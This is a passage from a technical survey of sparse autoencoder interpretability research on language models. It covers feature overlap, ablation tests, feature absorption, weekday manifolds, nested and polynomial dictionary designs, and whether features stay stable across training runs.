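Differences of two or five features from one set of prompts could easily be chance. The comparison needs at least 20 or so countries and several relations, and the averages should treat each country as one observation, because prompts about the same country aren't independent. It should also include only facts that GPT-2 small can recall, at least in the sense that it gives the right answer a higher probability than the answers for other countries.

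The choice of layer also matters. The country becomes noticeable at "is" only after layer 9, so Bloom's layer 8 dictionary should show few shared features for the entity there, and the layer 10 and 11 dictionaries should show more. If the relation reaches the last token first, as it does in larger models, its features should appear in earlier layers than the entity's. Finding this pattern would help confirm that the subtractions measure what they should.

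### Removing the shared features

Even a well-controlled comparison shows only when features are active. To test whether GPT-2 uses them, researchers have to change them and measure how the output changes. Hoang and colleagues did this after comparing feature sets across tasks in Gemma 2 2B.

The researcher should choose which features to remove using one group of countries and test the removal on another. To target the relation, they could select features that are active on most capital prompts in both wordings but on few currency prompts. They could then subtract these features' contributions from the original vector at "is", which keeps the dictionary's errors out of the result.

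The effect of removing the shared features should depend on what they represent. If they represent the relation, removing them from a capital prompt should lower the score of "Paris" relative to other words associated with France, such as "French" or "euro". The same should happen to the capitals of new countries, with little effect on the currency prompts. If they represent the entity, "Paris" should fall relative to "Tokyo", and the French currency should fall relative to the Japanese one. If they represent the template, removing them should affect all the answers about equally, or make words of a different grammatical kind more likely.

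GPT-2 small gives the correct capital a probability of only about 5%, so comparing the scores of candidate answers is more informative than looking at the model's top prediction. The test also needs a control in which the researcher removes the same number of other features with similar activations. Without one, any effect might come just from damaging the vector.

If removing the relation features doesn't change the answer, they may still matter, because other features may carry the same information, as probably happened in one version of Yang and colleagues' dictionary. Setting the relation features to their values from a currency prompt would be a sharper test. If they control the relation, the answer for France should move from "Paris" towards the currency.

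The matched-text study ablated selective features but not shared ones. In GPT-2 small, removing the selective feature for a topic and form had an effect in 4 of 12 mathematical conditions and 3 of 32 others, where each condition was one form at one layer. The largest effect was at layer 10, where removing the feature for German changed about 58% of the outputs. These results show that some selective features affect the output, but not whether the features that two forms have in common carry their shared meaning.

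### Why related inputs can have little overlap

Low overlap is as ambiguous as high overlap. A dictionary may have split a broad feature into narrower ones that never activate together but have similar decoder directions. The Jaccard score and the cosine of the activations both treat these narrower features as unrelated, because each is a separate entry in the feature list.

A comparison of the reconstructed vectors avoids this. It multiplies each pair of activations by the dot product of the two decoder directions:

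$$\cos(\hat{x},\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)}{\big\lVert \sum_i f_i d_i \big\rVert\,\big\lVert \sum_j g_j d_j \big\rVert}$$

This leaves out the dictionary's bias. In the first example, suppose the directions for France and Japan have a cosine of 0.6 and all other directions are at right angles. With the "is" feature left out, the cosine between the two inputs rises from 16 / 50, or 0.32, to 31 / 50, or 0.62. The activations haven't changed, but the measure now includes the similarity between the two country features' directions.

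The days of the week are a real example from GPT-2 small. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped the roughly 25,000 features in Bloom's layer 7 dictionary into 1,000 clusters with similar decoder directions. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's vectors using only that cluster's features, then plotted the results along the directions of greatest variation. In one cluster, the points for Monday to Sunday lay on a circle in the correct order. Other clusters gave circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

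Only the group of features together represents the whole circle. A circle lies in a plane, so two features and a suitable bias could describe every point on it, but both would have to be active almost all the time. Engels and colleagues tested this on an artificial circle. The sum of activations, which the L1 penalty is meant to reduce, was about 1.93 with two features and 1.27 with ten, because each of the ten could respond mainly to one part of the circle. In a similar experiment, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* found that dictionaries of up to 24 features could keep reducing the loss slightly by dividing a circle into smaller arcs.

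If a dictionary describes the circle of weekdays with two features shared by all seven days, Monday and Tuesday activate the same features in different amounts, and their Jaccard score is 1. If it gives each day its own feature, the score is 0, even though the model's vectors are the same. The Jaccard score therefore depends on how the dictionary divides the circle as well as on how similar the model's representations are.

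The connection would still be visible in the decoder directions. On an evenly spaced circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.62, while days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. Real weekday features probably also share a "day of the week" component, since Engels and colleagues found that the strongest variation within the cluster was in overall intensity. If that component made up 80% of each direction's squared length, neighbouring days would have a cosine of 0.92 and the most distant ones 0.62. All the weekday directions would then be similar, even though no two of the features were active on the same day.

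It's unclear whether GPT-2 small uses its circle of weekdays. Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and it answered 8 of 49 correctly, compared with 7 expected from guessing. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered 31 and 29 correctly. In those models, moving a day to another point on the circle changed the answer, and in the early layers this had almost as much effect as replacing the whole vector. For Mistral, a circle found by clustering dictionary features worked nearly as well as one found with a supervised probe. These experiments suggest that a group of features can represent something the model uses even if the features never activate together.

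Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that clustering features by decoder direction didn't always identify the ones that belong together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, they studied curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B, including those for days, ages, temperatures and colours. Dictionaries often divided these structures unevenly, with many narrow features for some parts and several redundant ones for others. They also looked for features that activate together more or less often than chance would predict. Weekday features should activate together much less often than chance, since a single token rarely refers to two days.

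Another option is to train dictionaries whose units are already groups of directions, as Dalili and Mahdavi did on GPT-2. One of their groups responds to days, months, years and seasons. "Monday" and "September" would share this group, whereas in an ordinary dictionary they might share no date feature. Counting shared groups could therefore make the two words seem much more closely related in GPT-2 than counting shared features would.

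The same approach could help with countries. If "France" and "Japan" activate different features in Bloom's dictionary, a researcher can compare the decoder directions of those features with each other and with those of features for unrelated names, such as "Townsend". If the two country features are much more similar to each other than to the features for unrelated names, the dictionary probably represents "country" inside both of them, and the two inputs share few features because of how it splits the concept.

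## Would a larger model or another dictionary give more general features?

Three things could explain why so many features in GPT-2 small look narrow. The model may be too small to represent much beyond particular words and names. The autoencoder's objective may favour narrow features regardless of what the model represents. Or the training text may mention some entities so often that each gets its own feature. Testing these explanations separately requires changing the model's size, the objective or the training text while keeping the other two fixed, but most comparisons between small and large models change all three.

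A feature can be general across languages and media, or across entities. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, Korean text and photographs is general in the first sense but still entity-specific. A feature for bridges would be general in the second sense. A larger model could produce more features of one kind without producing more of the other.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

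The best-known features of a larger model come from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language they show, including Korean, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary only on text.

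Other features were general in the second sense. One responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, to similar bugs in C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to typos in English prose. When the researchers forced it to a high value on correct code, Claude made up an error message. Another was active on the names of functions that add numbers, even those that did so only by calling another function. Forcing this feature on made Claude treat other code as if it involved addition, so the feature seems to mark the operation of addition.

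The model and its training text limit which features any dictionary can contain. A dictionary's encoder is too simple to compute what a function does, so the model must already compute it. GPT-2 small almost certainly doesn't, and in that case no dictionary trained on it could contain the addition feature. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 almost entirely on English, so the model was unlikely to develop features that work across languages.

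The dictionaries trained on Claude had many entity-specific features, including ones for Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher and Amelia Earhart. Larger dictionaries had narrower features. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

Templeton and colleagues also found that a concept is more likely to have its own feature if it is mentioned more often. They searched for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name appears in text like the dictionary's training data. A concept had an even chance of its own feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million features in use, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. They measured this in Claude, but if it also holds for Bloom's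 GPT-2 dictionaries, an entity would need about one mention in 25,000 tokens to have an even chance, which is about how often the "Abe" feature is active.

By this rule, a larger dictionary of the ordinary kind should contain more entity-specific features. The rule also implies that training text is a cause of narrow features, but not whether the dictionary's training text or the model's is responsible. The text used to train Claude's dictionaries closely resembled the text Anthropic used to train Claude, so a frequent name was frequent in both.

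Comparing Claude with GPT-2 small doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the dictionaries differ in size too. Claude's smallest dictionary has 43 times as many features as one of Bloom's, and its largest has over 1,300 times as many. The text and the number of active features also differ.

Later results from larger models are mixed. Gemma 2 9B's activations look more alike than GPT-2 small's across different forms of a topic, but features active on nearly all text could explain the difference. *Beyond Token Scale* gives more direct evidence from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. A judge looked at ten strong examples for each of 1,000 randomly chosen features from an ordinary dictionary, and passed a feature if at least six examples shared a meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 172 passed. A feature that responds only to a name would presumably fail,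 so most features can be tied to surface patterns even in a model over 70 times the size of GPT-2 small.

### Nested dictionaries

A change to the objective can protect general features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. Each must reconstruct the model's vector without help from the features outside it:

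$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, and *M* is the list of sizes. Another term, not shown, revives inactive features. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose, for example, that the vector at the name "Lily" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, "female" and "Lily", and the smallest dictionary has room only for "female". If the "female" feature is active, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1. If a "Lily" feature in a larger dictionary has absorbed the concept and "female" is inactive, the error is 2. Absorption adds 1 to the squared error each time "Lily" appears, but with λ = 0.1 and an L1 penalty on both the smallest and the full reconstruction, it reduces the penalty by only about 0.16. In an ordinary dictionary,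 absorption also reduces the L1 penalty but doesn't add this error.

Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries for a four-layer model trained on children's stories. The model's vectors have 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 small. A dictionary of 300 features had a feature for female words, which was active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was inactive on "Lily", which had its own feature. A nested dictionary of about 25,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general feature for female words was still active on both names.

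On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active features per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary with the same sparsity rule. It needed one feature per letter on average, while the ordinary dictionary needed three. But it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues also report better scores on two tests of removing one concept without disturbing others, but Chanin concluded in his audit that nobody should use either test to evaluate sparse autoencoders.

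Nesting only partly protects features from absorption. Over half of the features in the Gemma dictionary belong only to the largest size, and the loss includes no reconstruction that uses some of these but not others, so it does not prevent them from absorbing one another. Nesting also keeps the narrow features, so it adds general features alongside those for entities.

The gain looks smaller in GPT-2 small, where a nested dictionary did only modestly better than TopK on Dalili and Mahdavi's measure for families of concepts. That measure and the first-letter test capture different things, so the smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean nesting works less well in small models.

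### A decoder that models combinations

Ordinary decoders add features together, which creates a separate reason for composite features. If the model's vector at "Starbucks" contains "star", "coffee" and something else that appears only when the two combine, adding a "star" feature to a "coffee" feature can't produce the extra part. The dictionary then needs a "Starbucks" feature. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, added terms for such combinations. In simplified form, the reconstruction is

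$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\, d_{ij} + \dots$$

The direction $d_{ij}$ contributes only when features *i* and *j* are both active, and further terms cover groups of three. With 16,384 features, there are far too many pairs for each to have its own direction, so the decoder builds the pair directions from a few dozen shared ones. The encoder has the same form as before.

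They tested the design by checking whether a single feature could predict a broad property of a text, such as its language, its topic or the profession of the person it describes. For each property, they chose the feature whose average activation differed most between texts with and without it, then trained a simple classifier on that feature. All the dictionaries had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. The table gives mean F1 scores for the TopK versions over six sets of tasks. The five-feature scores are the one-feature scores plus the gains reported in the paper.

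| Model | One feature: ordinary | One feature: PolySAE | Five features: ordinary | Five features: PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

In GPT-2 small, changing the dictionary but not the language model improved the best single feature by 10.8 points. Some of the narrowness of the features in its ordinary dictionaries must therefore come from the dictionaries rather than the model. With five features, the difference shrank to 2.4 points, so the ordinary dictionary contained most of the same information but spread it over several features. On Gemma 2 2B, the gain with one feature was tiny, and with five features the ordinary dictionary did better.

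Random variation in the test is unlikely to explain the result for GPT-2 small. When Chanin repeated a five-feature version of this kind of test on one Gemma dictionary, the scores varied so little that a difference of about one point would be meaningful. It is less clear that the combination terms caused the gain, because Koromilas and colleagues also changed how the decoder builds its ordinary directions. Their main comparison of design choices covers only versions with combination terms. Testing a version with the new construction but no combination terms would separate the two effects.

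They also used the features to steer GPT-2 small's output. After a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" from PolySAE made the model name Keystone XL, while the ordinary dictionary's directions made it name Trans Mountain. PolySAE made the intended word more likely than the ordinary dictionary did for 21 of 27 such concepts. Because this experiment only added the two features' own directions, it suggests that PolySAE's directions are better, but it isn't evidence that GPT-2 combines features by multiplying them.

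The design also doesn't remove the main advantage of an "Einstein" feature, which is that it takes up fewer of the 64 available places than separate features would. Without the combination terms, Koromilas and colleagues' nested dictionary for GPT-2 small scored 65.7 with one feature, the same as the version without nesting.

### Encoding passages instead of tokens

The dictionaries discussed so far all decompose one token's vector at a time, which favours features for individual words. *Beyond Token Scale* tested dictionaries that work on passages instead, using layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. One design, Mean-Chunk, averages the model's vectors over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and reconstructs the average. Another, Cross-Chunk, uses that average to predict the average of a neighbouring passage.

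Averaging over a passage favours concepts that persist through it. A concept of strength 10 that appears on one token out of 128 contributes only 0.08 to the average, while a topic of strength 1 that is present throughout contributes 1. A feature for the topic therefore reduces the squared error by 1, compared with 0.006 for a feature for the single-token concept.

In the ordinary dictionary, 17.2% of features passed the judge's test for meaning, compared with 34.8% in the Mean-Chunk one. The researchers also looked for features that detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another. When they rewrote passages to remove giveaway words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan, the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of them, while the features from two token-level dictionaries detected less than 5%. On the original wording, one of the token-level dictionaries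 had the highest detection rate for reasoning passages overall, so its features seem to rely on vocabulary.

The results are more modest on a broader score, which averages the detection rate on passages that contain the reasoning without the usual words and the rejection rate on passages that contain those words without the reasoning. The ordinary dictionary scored 46.6%, and three versions of a design that combines Mean-Chunk and Cross-Chunk scored between 59% and 64%. A feature that never activated would score 50%, since it would detect none of the first group and correctly reject all of the second.

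The comparison is well controlled because the model, layer, text, dictionary size and average number of active features were the same. It shows that an ordinary dictionary can miss general information in the model. The method is little help in locating a fact within a short prompt, though, because averaging over "The capital of France is" would mix the vectors at "France" and "is". *Beyond Token Scale* didn't include GPT-2, which may represent backtracking too weakly for any dictionary to find.

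### Do different training runs find the same features?

If features belong to the model, retraining a dictionary from a different random starting point should recover them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same text in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner in the other dictionary, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

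Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the feature matched to it in a second dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of their features in common, so training a larger one doesn't solve the problem.

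This seems to conflict with Leask and colleagues' finding that 94% of features in a GPT-2 dictionary had a close match in another. The sparsity rule explains much of the difference. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared them with other designs. They call a feature stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it has a match in at most 5%.

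| Sparsity rule | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

Bloom trained his GPT-2 dictionaries with an L1 penalty, so features such as the one for France would probably reappear if he retrained the dictionaries. OpenAI's dictionaries use TopK with 32 active features, and a larger share of their features may not reappear after retraining.

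Removing unstable features did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. Unstable features also tend to be narrower. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels and "phrase" in 4%, compared with 11% and 32% for stable features. Looking only at features that recur would therefore make a dictionary seem somewhat more general.

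As a group, the unstable features occupy much the same part of GPT-2's vector space in every run, even though the individual directions change. In an artificial test with 32 dimensions, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 concepts in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features for the 20 had about a 25% chance of reappearing. Many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well, much as different dictionaries could divide GPT-2's circle of weekdays in different places.

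They also repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable features disappeared. Stability therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned and doesn't come from the text or the architecture alone. A stable feature can still be a composite, but stability is a better check than automatic labelling, which still gave high scores to features from the random model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports the same problem with automatic labelling for Pythia models of many sizes.

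More training doesn't remove the disagreement between runs. In GPT-2, about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Nesting doesn't guarantee consistent features across runs either, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Another proposed fix builds features from examples in the data, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the evidence for it came from runs that started with the same decoder, which could by itself make their features agree.

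### Do trained features beat random ones?

A harsher test replaces part of the dictionary with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder stayed random. In a third, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The main results compare these partly random dictionaries with fully trained ones.

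| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a property from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about an entity (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These small gaps suggest that a dictionary can do well on standard tests without having found the model's own features. But the soft-frozen version, which comes closest to full training, is far from random. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept. A feature with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that concept, while the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.1.

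Fully freezing the decoder makes a larger difference. The RAVEL score falls to 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained dictionaries, and variance explained falls from 0.85 to 0.58. Some learning of directions therefore helps. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives two further replies. The partly random dictionaries fall behind by 3.0 to 7.9% of the trained score when a classifier can use five features instead of one. Dictionaries with a frozen random decoder also gave much less control than trained ones in Makelov and colleagues' name task on GPT-2 small. However, the trained dictionaries' advantage disappears when they are trained on web text, as most public GPT-2 dictionaries are, which weakens the second reply.

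Better tests can distinguish trained dictionaries from untrained ones. Using annotated images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that scores based on matching features to known concepts dropped sharply for untrained dictionaries, while a monosemanticity score barely changed. Random controls can also show that a result doesn't depend on learned features. The method in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) detected fine-tuning just as well with a random dictionary as with a trained one, so the paper makes no claim about the trained features.

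Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial vectors from 3,200 known concepts, some far more common than others, which shows which concepts a dictionary finds. All four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most common. When every concept was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the uneven frequencies were enough to make it miss most of the concepts in the first test. The other three designs recovered almost none when frequencies were equal.

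### What has been tested with the model held fixed

Experiments that varied the sparsity rule, the random initialization and the form of the decoder while keeping GPT-2 small fixed show that the dictionary affects how general its features look. The large reduction in absorption from nesting comes from Gemma 2 2B, and the results for whole passages come from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Yang and colleagues' labelled slots also gave GPT-2 general relation features, but only after the model was fine-tuned.

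None of these experiments measured the share of entity-specific features before and after the change. A dictionary can gain a good feature for "French text" or "starts with L" and still have just as many features for particular people and places.

None of them changed only the training text either. A study could do this by keeping GPT-2 small fixed and training two dictionaries on two copies of the same passages, one of them with country names replaced so that every country appears equally often. If the dictionary trained on the balanced copy had no France feature, and a general country feature was active on "France" instead, the uneven frequency of country names in the original text would be responsible for the France feature.

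The reverse experiment, changing the model while keeping the dictionary the same, has only been done roughly. Koromilas and colleagues used ordinary dictionaries with the same number of features and the same sparsity in all four models, and the scores did not improve steadily with model size. With one feature, Gemma 2 2B scored 67.7 and GPT-2 small scored 67.1. However, the layers and some of the training text differed, and 16,384 features are 21 times the number of dimensions in GPT-2 small but only 7 times the number in Gemma.

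The GPT-2 models would allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI trained all four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same text. A researcher could train two dictionaries on each model at the same relative depth, one with a fixed total number of features and one with a fixed number per activation dimension. Applying the precision and recall test to a random sample of features from each dictionary would show whether entity-specific features are less common in larger models.
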